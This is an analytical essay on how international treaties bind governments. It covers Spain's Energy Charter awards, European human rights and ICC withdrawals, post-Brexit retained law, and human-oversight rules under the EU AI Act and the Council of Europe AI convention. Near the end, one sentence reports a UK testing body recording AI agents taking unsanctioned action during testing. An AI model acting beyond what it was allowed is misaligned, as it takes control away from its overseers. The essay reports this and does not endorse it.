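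A creditor with a judgment against a foreign state may still collect nothing in the United States, because American law protects the state's property separately from its immunity to being sued. According to Crónica Económica, British courts have provisionally frozen Spanish state property in London, including the building of the Instituto Cervantes, which teaches Spanish.

In Belgium, creditors trying to collect awards from Spain obtained orders freezing €482 million in fees that airlines pay to cross Spanish airspace. Eurocontrol, which is based in Brussels, collects these fees and passes them to Enaire, Spain's state air traffic company. But EU law binds Belgian judges. In October 2026 a Belgian court sided with Spain against Blasket, a fund that buys awards, and Spain recovered €75.7 million, according to Economía Digital's *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos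 renovables* (2026).

Most of the original investors have sold their awards to funds like Blasket. Antin sold its award while bidding for Opdenergy, a Spanish renewable energy company, and promised not to bring new claims against Spain. It wanted to keep doing business in the country, so it had a reason to end its dispute with the government. The fund that bought the award had no such reason, and the claim continued. This supports the argument that private enforcement is persistent. It also means that much of the compensation may go to people who never built anything in Spain and whom the treaty was never meant to reassure.

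### Leaving the treaty

Spain gave notice in April 2024 that it was leaving the Energy Charter Treaty, and the EU did the same in June. The EU said the treaty no longer fitted its climate policy and conflicted with its legal system. Each withdrawal took effect a year later but did not cancel existing awards or end pending cases.

The treaty also has a sunset clause, which protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. Investments made in Spain before it left are therefore protected until April 2045. Italy left the treaty in January 2016, but the clause allowed the British oil company Rockhopper to bring a claim the following year over Italy's refusal to let it develop an offshore field. A tribunal awarded Rockhopper about €190 million in 2022, but an ICSID committee annulled the award in 2025.

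A twenty-year sunset clause keeps an investment treaty's obligations in force after a state withdraws. Without one, a government planning a policy reversal could avoid them by leaving the treaty first. Twenty years is longer than almost any government lasts, so a minister cannot expect to escape the obligations by withdrawing. Few treaties of other kinds bind a departing state for so long.

EU governments have tried to remove this protection through a separate agreement. In it, 26 member states and the EU declare that the Energy Charter Treaty's arbitration clause has never applied between an EU investor and another member state, and that the sunset clause cannot be a basis for such cases. Clyde & Co's *Spotlight on Investment Arbitration in Spain* (2025) predicts that many tribunals will still accept these cases, especially at ICSID or outside the EU, where the rulings of the Court of Justice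 do not directly bind them. The governments say they are only clarifying what the treaty always meant, but investors can reply that Spain took part in dozens of arbitrations under the clause.

The agreement does not affect investors from outside the EU, so a Japanese company that built a plant in Spain before the withdrawal can still bring a claim until 2045. Whether a German company with an identical plant can obtain compensation may depend on where the tribunal sits and where Spain keeps its property. The sunset clause protects investors well when one government withdraws alone, but much less when the investor's own government also wants to end the clause.

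## Human rights treaties and what happens when states leave

Unlike investment treaties, human rights treaties let a state's own citizens bring a claim against it. They offer no market access and very little money, and many let a state leave within a year, so it is less obvious why a government would expect such a treaty to restrain its successors.

### Why new democracies wanted a human rights court

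*The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (Moravcsik, 2000) examines how European governments negotiated the European Convention on Human Rights in 1949 and 1950 in the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. The convention took effect in 1953, and its court in Strasbourg can rule that a law passed by an elected parliament violates someone's rights.

Moravcsik argues that a government accepts a binding human rights court when it fears its possible successors more than the judges. Every government gives up some freedom of action by joining, but a new democracy with strong communist or fascist parties gains a court that may restrain those parties if they win power. An old and secure democracy gains almost nothing. The theory therefore predicts that new democracies would demand a binding court and that established democracies and dictatorships would oppose it. If great powers had imposed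 the European Convention on Human Rights, or if old democracies had persuaded others to accept it, Britain should have led the campaign.

He tested this on two questions: whether all members should have to accept the court's jurisdiction, and whether they should all have to let individuals bring cases.

| Type of government in 1950 | Supported both obligations | Did not support both |
|---|---|---|
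| New democracy (since 1920 or later) | Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, West Germany | None |
| Established democracy | Belgium | Britain, Denmark, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden |
| Unstable or undemocratic | None | Greece, Turkey |

Whether a state had colonies or had been invaded by Germany is a weaker explanation for its position on a binding court. Among the colonial powers, France and Belgium supported the court, while Britain and the Netherlands opposed it. Germany had invaded countries on both sides.

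The negotiators' words also support Moravcsik. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the convention's main French advocate, asked whether Fascism would have triumphed in Italy if an international trial had followed the murder of the socialist deputy Giacomo Matteotti. The Communists were then the largest party in France by votes. British officials had no such worry. A Foreign Office lawyer wrote that they were "dead against anything like an international court" that individuals could use, and the Lord Chancellor feared that judges could no longer jail litigants for throwing eggs at them. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told his negotiators to veto compulsory individual claims even if Britain stood alone. Britain got both obligations made optional and also sought a clause letting states leave on six months' notice.

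Fifteen countries are a small sample, and Moravcsik had confidential records only from Britain. Governments' later behavior is a bigger problem for his argument. Sweden and Denmark, which had opposed compulsory individual claims, accepted them voluntarily by 1953. Italy did not accept them until 1973, and France did not ratify the convention until 1974 or let individuals use it until 1981. Italy and France had the largest communist parties in Western Europe, yet throughout the years when they might have needed full protection most, they went without the system they had argued for. Ireland and West Germany did accept individual claims early, so the theory is not simply wrong, but governments found it easier to support a court in negotiations than to submit to one.

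A later article, *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty*, makes the related criticism that Moravcsik and those who followed him tested the theory on decisions that do not necessarily give an institution real power to monitor and expose undemocratic behaviour.

### Enforcement without trade or money

Someone who believes a state has violated the convention must first try that state's own courts. If that fails, the person can apply to the court in Strasbourg. The court can order compensation, usually a modest sum, but it cannot repeal a law or reinstate a judge. A committee of the member governments then monitors whether the state complies.

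In the rule for reversals, S is therefore small, and most of the pressure has to come through D, the political damage at home. According to Moravcsik, most of the negotiators expected a ruling from abroad to prompt voters, parliaments and national judges to press the government to comply. Governments have often complied, changing their laws on wiretapping, censorship and the treatment of prisoners. When the court ruled in 1999 against Britain's ban on gay people in the armed forces, the government immediately announced that it would obey.

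National judges can also apply the convention themselves. Britain's Human Rights Act, in force since 2000, lets people rely on it in ordinary courts. As with EU law, this depends on the judges being independent.

The Council of Europe's heaviest penalty is expulsion. After army officers seized power in Greece in 1967, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden brought a case against the country under the European Convention on Human Rights. All four had resisted binding enforcement of the convention in 1950. Greece left the Council in December 1969, just before the other members could suspend it, and returned in 1974 after the dictatorship collapsed over its failed intervention in Cyprus. The convention had not prevented the coup or ended the regime.

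The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia ceased to be bound by the European Convention on Human Rights that September, and nobody can bring a case against it at the European Court of Human Rights over anything it has done since. Expulsion therefore takes the court away from the people who probably need it most, which is a good reason for other governments to hesitate before expelling a state.

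### Do international organisations keep democracies alive?

Jon Pevehouse's *Democracy from Above* (2005), a statistical study of regional organisations from 1950 to 1992, found that countries were more likely to become democracies, and new democracies more likely to survive, when they joined organisations whose members were mostly democratic. Joining can reassure investors and army officers at home that a new government will respect their interests, and the other members can threaten to punish a coup.

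A democracy may survive because it has become secure, or because something keeps delaying a collapse that remains possible. Poast and Urpelainen (2015), in *How International Organizations Support Democratization*, tried to separate the two. Their sample starts in 1965 and excludes established democracies. The statistical model they used assumes that some new democracies have consolidated, meaning that they no longer face any risk of collapse, while the rest remain at risk. The share of democracies still alive after t years is then

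π + (1 − π)S(t)

Here π is the share that has consolidated and S(t) is the share of the others that survive for t years. An international organisation might raise either. Poast and Urpelainen found that membership helped countries consolidate but did little to prevent collapse in those that remained at risk. In *Organizing Democracy* (2018) they explain this by the practical help organisations give. A new government often lacks the expertise and public services it needs to win acceptance, and an organisation can help provide them.

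The two effects, more democracies consolidating and a lower risk of collapse among the rest, are hard to tell apart. In an invented example, 40% of new democracies have consolidated and the others face a 5% risk of collapse each year, so 76% survive for ten years. Raising the consolidated share to 60% increases that figure to 84%, and so does cutting the yearly risk to 3% instead. After thirty years, survival would still be similar, at 69% in the first case and 64% in the second. Researchers never observe which countries have consolidated, so the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

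Poast and Urpelainen found little effect when a government plans to reverse reforms. If they are right, this is a problem for the idea of an external anchor, which is supposed to guard against such reversals.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Democracy Promotion*, Meyerrose (2020) finds that new democracies were more likely to backslide if they belonged to organisations that promote democracy. These organisations mostly support elections and the executive, and neglect parliaments, parties and courts. They deal with ministers, who gain power over everyone else at home. Their membership conditions also leave parties with fewer policies to compete over, which makes it harder for a strong opposition to develop. EU accession offers some support for this, since parliaments had to pass a great deal of law negotiated by ministers and had little power to change it.

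Much of the conflict between these findings arises because the studies measured different outcomes. Pevehouse, Poast and Urpelainen examined whether democracies ended, while Meyerrose examined whether elected leaders weakened them. Hungary joined NATO and the EU and had no coup, so for many years it was a success by the first measure and a failure by the second. An organisation could well make a coup less likely while giving an elected prime minister more power.

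Selection may explain some of the rest, because only a country that is still a democracy can backslide. If membership prevents collapse, members will spend more years at risk of erosion, and some of them will erode. The Baltic states also joined the same organisations as Hungary, on much the same terms, without a comparable decline. Meyerrose's account is persuasive about how membership can strengthen a leader who already wants fewer checks, but less persuasive about why such leaders win elections.

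Cottiero and Haggard find that belonging to organisations whose other members are deeply authoritarian is associated with a move towards autocracy. Their study of 29 such organisations describes how these organisations harm democracy.

Moravcsik suggested that his argument also applied to the International Criminal Court (ICC), which began work in 2002 and tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Beth Simmons and Allison Danner tested a version of this argument in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (2010). They found that two groups of countries had joined most readily: peaceful countries with accountable governments, which had little to fear from the ICC, and countries with recent civil wars and weak courts, which had far more reason to fear it. Simmons and Danner argued that leaders in the second group were trying to show that they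 had given up atrocities, and found that joining was associated with steps towards peace.

Terrence Chapman and Stephen Chaudoin found nearly the opposite in *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court* (2013). In their analysis, undemocratic countries with weak courts and a violent past tended not to join. The evidence that violent governments join to bind themselves is weak, because the result changes so much with the choice of method.

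### Notice periods and consent at home

The ease of leaving varies a great deal from one treaty to another.

| Treaty | Notice before exit takes effect |
|---|---|
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | No exit clause |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Six months, after at least five years as a party |
| Istanbul Convention on violence against women | Three to four months |
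| Rome Statute of the ICC | One year |
| EU treaties | Two years, unless the two sides agree otherwise |

North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, and the United Nations replied that it could do so only if every other party agreed. None of the other four treaties protects anyone for nearly as long after a state leaves as the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects existing investments for another twenty years. A notice period can still matter if an election falls within it, because a new government can withdraw the notice and keep the country in the treaty.

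A state that leaves a treaty also remains responsible for what happened while it was a member. The Philippines left the ICC in March 2019, a year after President Rodrigo Duterte announced the withdrawal in response to an inquiry into killings in his campaign against drugs. In March 2025 the police arrested Duterte in Manila and sent him to The Hague to answer for killings committed before the country left. His arrest still depended on a government willing to carry it out, and by then his successor's government had fallen out with his family.

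International law generally requires only a valid notice from the government to leave a treaty. National law determines whether parliament must also agree. In 2017 a South African court ruled that the government could not leave the ICC without parliament's approval, and the government withdrew its notice. The same year, Britain's Supreme Court held that ministers needed an act of Parliament before they could start to leave the EU. Turkey's courts, by contrast, have allowed the government to leave a treaty without parliament's approval.

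### Turkey leaves by presidential decision

In 2012 Turkey became the first country to ratify the Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on violence against women and domestic violence. The Turkish parliament had approved it with no votes against. The treaty requires states to provide shelters, prosecute offenders and accept visits from independent experts.

On 20 March 2021 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan withdrew Turkey from the Istanbul Convention by a decision published overnight, with no vote in parliament. His office said people trying to "normalise homosexuality" had hijacked the convention. Turkey's constitution requires parliament to approve most treaties but does not say who may end them. Erdoğan relied on a decree he had issued in 2018, which gave the president this power. Women's groups and bar associations sued, and in July 2022 a chamber of the Council of State,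 the highest administrative court, rejected their case by three votes to two.

Turkey had left the Istanbul Convention by 1 July 2021, a little over three months after deciding to withdraw. Foreign governments and the European Commission criticised the decision but imposed no real penalty. Accession talks had already stalled, so the EU had little left to withhold.

After leaving the Istanbul Convention, Turkey kept its 2012 law on violence against women, which lets courts and officials order an abuser to stay away from a victim. But the withdrawal ended monitoring by outside experts and removed an obligation that Turkish lawyers could cite. Campaigners now have to defend the law without that support against parties that want to repeal it.

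### Latvia votes to leave and then waits

Latvia ratified the Istanbul Convention in November 2023, seven and a half years after signing it. On 30 October 2025, after 13 hours of debate, its parliament voted to leave. According to Pulse-Z's *Parliament votes to withdraw from Istanbul Convention*, 56 deputies voted in favour and 32 against. The Union of Greens and Farmers, a party in Prime Minister Evika Siliņa's coalition, sided with the opposition. Opponents of the convention objected mainly to its definition of gender as a social role.

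In Latvia, unlike in Turkey, the decision needed more than one signature. President Edgars Rinkēvičs sent the law back to parliament because it could harm Latvia's international standing, according to FREE Policy Briefs. More than 10,000 people protested in Riga and more than 60,000 signed an appeal to the president, according to Daily Baltic's *Next Saeima may shelve convention debate, but referendum needs constitutional change* (2026). Diplomats from several large European countries also expressed concern. On 5 November parliament returned the bill to committee and set a deadline of 1 November 2026 for amendments, leaving the decision to the winners of the October 2026 election.

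The election left the matter unsettled. Andris Kulbergs, the prime minister, suggested a consultative referendum, according to Via Baltica's *Latvia* (2026), but a constitutional lawyer said that this would require amending the constitution. In November Kulbergs's United List formed a coalition with the National Alliance. The two parties have 51 of the 100 seats (Daily Baltic's *Kulbergs secures National Alliance support for new government* (2026)), and both had supported withdrawal in 2025. But a United List politician had said after the election that divisive questions could wait, and leaving the convention is not among the coalition programme's priorities listed in Daily Baltic's *Kulbergs coalition plans ministry reforms and a development fund* (2026).

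The new parliament can revive the bill or leave it off the agenda. Even a withdrawal notice sent in November 2026 could not take effect before March 2027, so Latvia remains bound for now. The convention survived in 2025 because Latvia's constitution and people who objected at once delayed the withdrawal. Foreign disapproval probably mattered more in Latvia than in Turkey because many Latvians see their ties with Western Europe as protection against Russia.

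Leaving the Istanbul Convention would also change less for Latvia than supporters of withdrawal suggest. The EU itself joined the convention in 2023, and ECA Maastricht explains that this makes it binding on all 27 members in areas where the EU has authority, such as asylum. In 2024 the EU also adopted a directive on violence against women that every member must write into national law by June 2027. Latvia could escape these obligations only by leaving the EU.

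### Hungary's year of notice

Viktor Orbán announced in April 2025 that Hungary would leave the International Criminal Court (ICC). He was hosting the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who was under an ICC arrest warrant for suspected war crimes in Gaza. Hungary was still a member and had a duty to detain him, but did not. ICC judges ruled that July that Hungary had broken its obligations and referred the matter to the other member states, which imposed no penalty. Hungary had never fully written the court's statute into its own law, so its commitment had already been partly ineffective for more than twenty years.

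Hungary's parliament approved the withdrawal by 134 votes to 37, according to Statement's *Hungary Drops Plan to Leave International Criminal Court* (2026). Hungary gave notice on 2 June 2025, so under the one-year rule the withdrawal would take effect on 2 June 2026. The election that removed Orbán took place seven weeks before that date.

Péter Magyar had said the day after his victory that Hungary would stay in the ICC. In late May the new parliament repealed the exit law by 133 votes to 37, as De Ruiter and K.Racz (2026) report in *Hungarian lawmakers vote to reverse exit from ICC initiated by Orbán*. Fidesz complained that the fast-track procedure left no time for a real debate. The United Nations, which administers the treaty, recorded the withdrawal of the notice on 29 May, four days before the exit would have taken effect.

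If the Rome Statute had the Istanbul Convention's shorter notice period, Hungary would have left the International Criminal Court before the end of 2025 and would have had to ratify the statute again to rejoin. The one-year notice period did not deter Orbán, but it gave voters a chance to change the government before the withdrawal took effect. That was partly luck, since a withdrawal announced just after an election would have taken effect before the next one. *Hungarian Parliamentarians Vote to Support the International Criminal Court*, published by PGA, a network of legislators who support the court, says that Hungary still needs to strengthen the domestic laws it needs to carry out its duties.

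The International Criminal Court is under pressure. Venezuela announced its exit in July 2026 and accused the court of geographical bias (Euronews, *Venezuela kilép a Nemzetközi Büntetőbíróságból*, 2026). In October, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and others rejected new American sanctions on the court, saying they could seriously obstruct its work (Magyar Hírlap, *Trump ellen fordultak a G7 országok*, 2026). A member government that expects the court to weaken has less reason to fear it now.

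### What Britain kept after leaving the EU

Britain's departure from the EU removed the outside obligation from thousands of laws at once, which allows a different test. A 2018 act copied almost all the EU law then in force into British law, so that shops, hospitals and banks would not suddenly be left without rules. This "retained EU law" continued to apply after Britain left the single market at the end of 2020, but Parliament could now repeal any of it.

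In September 2022 the British Conservative government proposed a bill under which EU-derived regulations would expire at the end of 2023 unless ministers decided to save them. Officials had not finished counting the regulations, and the total eventually passed 4,000. Trade unions feared that workers could lose holiday pay, and wildlife charities feared that protected habitats could lose their protection. The Institute of Directors, which represents business leaders, also objected because companies could not tell which rules would apply in a year's time.

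In May 2023 the business secretary, Kemi Badenoch, abandoned the general expiry date and instead published a list of about 600 laws to abolish, many of them obsolete. The rest stayed in force by default, so supporters of a rule no longer had to persuade a minister to save it. Its opponents now had to find the time and votes to abolish it.

| Area | What happened |
|---|---|
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | Dropped in the 2018 act |
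| Priority of EU-derived law over older British statutes | Ended after 2023 |
| Cap on bankers' bonuses | Abolished in October 2023 |
| Four weeks' minimum paid holiday | Kept |
| Data protection | Kept, with changes in 2025 |
| Protected habitats | Kept, with changes in 2025 |

Britain readily dropped the constitutional parts of EU law because they limited Parliament and few voters noticed them. It mostly kept the rules that workers, companies or campaigners used. In late 2023, ministers made new regulations to preserve some EU-derived rights on equal pay and pregnancy that would otherwise have lapsed.

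The House of Lords also defended some rules. In September 2023 it defeated a government attempt to drop a requirement derived from EU habitat law that had delayed new homes near polluted rivers. But the rules were less protected than before Brexit. In 2025 a Labour government passed a planning law that lets developers in some areas pay into a nature fund instead of meeting certain habitat requirements themselves. While Britain was in the EU, the Commission could have challenged such a law in court.

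In terms of the rule for reversals, pS fell sharply, but most of the rules survived because D was high enough and abolishing them took effort. The Conservatives' plans make this a reasonably demanding test, although the party had less than four years before it lost office. The present government does not want to move further from the EU. Eunews reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham called Brexit a failure at the EU–UK summit in November 2026.

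Britain still faced some outside pressure after leaving the EU. The 2020 trade agreement forbids it from weakening its labour and environmental standards in ways that affect trade or investment with the EU. The European Commission can withdraw its permission for companies to send personal data freely to Britain if British privacy law moves too far from the EU's. Either side can also end cooperation on extradition and policing if the other leaves the European Convention on Human Rights. In October 2025, the Conservative Party promised to leave the convention if it returned to power. Britain would have to give six months' notice, the period its ministers had asked for in 1950.

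## Which international obligations on human oversight of AI exist

Governments face fewer international obligations when they loosen safeguards on artificial intelligence than when they raise tariffs. The most demanding is the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers both companies and public authorities. The Council of Europe's convention on AI isn't in force yet. Some trade agreements limit what regulators can require of software companies, which can work against safeguards. Most other international commitments on AI are voluntary.

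### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act reserves most of its detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026), and AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery. A system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task in one of the listed areas may not count as high-risk.

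Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

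The Act generally does not require a person to approve each decision, as long as somebody can follow what the system is doing and intervene. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If EU or national lawmakers consider this rule disproportionate, they can waive it for policing, border control and asylum, where a false match can do serious harm.

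Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer understands a system well enough. A benefits officer who can overrule a system but confirms 200 of its decisions an hour meets the requirement on paper. To show that this oversight is ineffective, an inspector would need to measure how often the officer catches mistakes. Ben Green reviewed the research in 2022 and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight such policies expect of them. A government could therefore weaken the safeguard without changing the law, by accepting very little as proof of compliance.

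### Why one government cannot repeal it

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies in every member state without national legislation. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) describes it as a law that "fully harmonises" the rules on AI. If a national parliament passed a law exempting employers from Article 14, national judges would have to set that law aside, and the Commission could start an infringement procedure. To avoid the obligation, the member state would have to either persuade the rest of the EU to change the Act or leave the EU.

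National regulators handle most enforcement. They can fine a company that breaches the rules on high-risk AI up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. But each member state decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies, and each funds its own regulator. A government that uses AI to allocate benefits or select people for investigation can therefore leave the law in place while weakening the authority that checks compliance. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that recent amendments gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, which should help where a national regulator is unwilling to act.

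Full harmonisation also generally prevents member states from adding stricter requirements in the areas the Act covers, unless the Act allows them, as it does for laws that protect workers. EU law might therefore stop a national parliament from requiring a person to approve every decision by a high-risk system.

The Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. A surveillance system that ordinary police also use is therefore still covered. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020, in a case about phone and internet records, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But Verfassungsblog warns that the exclusion may add to the legal uncertainty in this field, and a government can exploit that uncertainty for years before a court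 rules.

Britain's experience suggests that EU membership makes rules on human oversight harder to weaken. Since 2018, EU data protection law has restricted decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. An organisation needs the person's consent, a contract that makes the decision necessary or a specific law, and in the first two cases the person can ask for a human to intervene. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU, but a 2025 act loosened them, which no member state could have done alone. Organisations can now make such decisions on most legal grounds, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. People can still demand human intervention and contest the result. In December 2025 the Commission nevertheless renewed its permission for companies to send personal data freely to Britain, so the remaining outside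 pressure did not prevent a moderate weakening.

### How the EU postponed its own rule

The EU can change the AI Act by its ordinary procedure, in which the Commission proposes a change and the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments agree to it. It has already done so once. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In summer 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year delay. A Commission spokesman said in July that there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed one in November.

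The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It postponed the application of Article 14 without changing its wording, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Used in listed areas, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
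| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay had a practical justification, because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late and many governments had not appointed regulators on time. The Commission's proposal, published by the Council of the European Union, mentions "implementation challenges that could jeopardise" the start of key provisions. It would be unfair to call the delay a disguised repeal, since the new dates are fixed and a rule protects no one if nobody knows how to follow it.

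If the amended Act keeps the approach of the 2024 transition rules, however, the delay will leave more systems outside its duties. Under those rules, most systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their makers change the design significantly, although public authorities have until August 2030 to bring theirs into line. The delay also resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, since companies that doubted the original deadline and postponed their preparations turned out to be right, and now have less reason to believe the new deadline of December 2027.

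### The candidate countries and Albania's AI "minister"

The AI Act is part of the acquis, so a country must be ready to apply it by the time it joins the EU. Until then the Act doesn't bind the country's government, although companies there must comply if they sell AI systems in the EU. In 2025 most candidates were still working on strategies and drafts. Ukraine's digital ministry, for example, had announced a plan to start with voluntary tools for companies and pass a law modelled on the Act later.

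The postponement also limits what the EU can check before a country joins. Montenegro could finish its accession talks about a year before Article 14 applies anywhere. The Commission can check whether Montenegro has a suitable law and a regulator, but it cannot yet compare how they work in practice with how a member state applies the article.

Albania has gone further than any other EU candidate in giving AI a public role. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, as a "minister" for public procurement. Rama said the government would gradually transfer decisions on tenders to Diella and that this would make tenders free of corruption. Legally, Diella is software and Rama is responsible for it. Reuters reported at the time that the government gave no details of any human oversight.

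Joining the EU probably would not force Albania to put a person in control of Diella, because public procurement is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk areas. The list includes systems that decide who can receive essential public benefits, but a tender normally concerns companies competing for a contract. Unless the EU extended the list, the human oversight requirement in Article 14 probably would not apply to a system that only ranked bids. Albania would still have to tell people who used Diella as an assistant that they were dealing with a machine.

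EU procurement law would probably constrain Diella more. It requires public bodies to give losing bidders reasons and to let them challenge the award before an independent body. Albania would need officials who could explain and defend Diella's decisions, which would be difficult if they didn't understand how it reached them.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe (2024) opened the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, for signature in Vilnius. Article 8 obliges each party to adopt or maintain measures to ensure that "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" are in place. Article 15 requires effective safeguards for people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects. Each party must also give an independent body the powers and resources to supervise compliance.

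None of these articles mentions human oversight in the sense of a person who can review or overrule a system. *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* traces how that idea disappeared from the drafts (Amoroso, 2025).

| Version | Human review of a decision | Option of dealing with a human |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 and January 2023 | A right | Required where appropriate |
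| July 2023 | Removed from the safeguards | Required where appropriate |
| December 2023 | "Importance" recognised, in brackets | Removed |
| Final text, 2024 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The negotiators met in private, so there is no public record of who wanted the change. Amoroso cites reports that non-European states, above all the United States, opposed any binding language on human involvement. The Council of Europe's own human rights commissioner and its parliamentary assembly both asked for human review to be restored to the text. European governments apparently accepted a weaker text to win American, Canadian and Japanese signatures. The United States signed the convention in September 2024 but has not ratified it, so despite the concession it is not yet bound to anything substantial.

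Human oversight remains in the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the convention. The report suggests that safeguards "should, for instance, include human oversight", and that where appropriate a system should have limits that the system itself cannot override. But it also states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention. Amoroso concludes that the report offers guidance but creates no duty.

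He finds a firmer basis in general human rights law, which obliges states to protect people's rights as well as not to violate them. AI systems make mistakes that a person would not make, so in his view a state that lets them decide on people's rights must have someone there to catch those mistakes. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that overseers do catch them, which research on automation bias makes uncertain. If the European Court of Human Rights accepted the argument, individuals could enforce the duty there, which the AI convention does not let them do.

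The phrase "adopt or maintain" is much weaker than a ban on reversing existing safeguards. According to the explanatory report, states can comply through laws they already have, and they may "simplify" those laws. They can also use guidance and other measures that are not legally binding. A government could probably replace a statute on human oversight with official advice, as long as it could argue that the remaining protection was adequate.

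### Private companies and national security

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each country can either apply the convention's main obligations or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. The country must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change that declaration at any time. A new government could move these companies from binding rules to voluntary ones without leaving the treaty.

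The declarations so far differ. Norway will apply the main obligations to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures, according to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. The EU has declared that it will apply these obligations to companies through the AI Act. Its promise to the other parties therefore depends on a law it can amend itself, and the convention gives them no clear ground to object to a delay like the one in the Omnibus.

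Countries do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect international law and the country's own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

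### Reports instead of penalties

Each country must report on its compliance within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports go to a conference of the parties, which also decides their format and can make recommendations. Countries that disagree about the convention are supposed to negotiate. It has no court of its own, imposes no fines and gives individuals no way to complain to an international body.

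As with older human rights treaties, most of the pressure to comply would have to come from domestic politics. A critical report could help journalists and opposition parties, as the monitoring of Romania's anti-corruption efforts did. But outside monitors assessed Romania's efforts, whereas governments report on their own performance under the AI convention.

A country can leave the convention with about three months' notice, but amending it is much harder because every party has to accept the change. This protects the text from governments that want to weaken it, but it also lets one reluctant party block a proper duty of human oversight.

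### Who has ratified it

The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

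In late October Overheid.nl still listed 21 signatories and only one ratification, the EU's. The convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, which the EU is not. No EU country has signed separately, since the EU acts for them on this subject, so those three will probably have to come from the 15 non-EU Council members that have signed, such as Britain, Norway and Switzerland. Even if four countries ratified in December 2026, the convention could not take effect before April 2027.

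Seven of the nine EU candidates, all except Serbia and Turkey, have signed the convention. Signing obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but not to carry out its terms. If Albania ratified the convention, it would apply to Diella as a system run by a public authority. Albania would then have to show that it had adequate oversight requirements, even though the AI Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out procurement.

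### The gap around general-purpose AI

The most capable AI systems are built on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies adapt for their own products. The convention covers AI systems in general and contains no duties specific to these models or the companies that train them. The AI Act, however, requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Omnibus, which delayed the rules for high-risk systems, did not suspend them. An official code of practice for these developers includes loss of human control among the risks they should assess.

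In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for similar duties in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions with no leading AI developer of their own. They examined laws, guidance, strategies and draft rules on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction had a binding rule requiring model developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the official bodies that test models had the power to act on the results.

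The study covers only written rules and leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. But it shows that if the EU loosened its own rules, it would have few partners whose laws would support them. It also notes that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action during testing. Such events happen before a model is released, when both the AI Act and the convention largely exempt research.

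EU rules might protect people elsewhere if companies applied them worldwide. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views on whether companies would. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give only European customers the full documentation, so other countries gain little. The other is that the EU's code requires changes to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would cost too much. The second argument is stronger for safety training, which changes how a model behaves, than for stop buttons or staff training, which a company can easily provide in only some countries.

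### Trade rules that limit AI regulation

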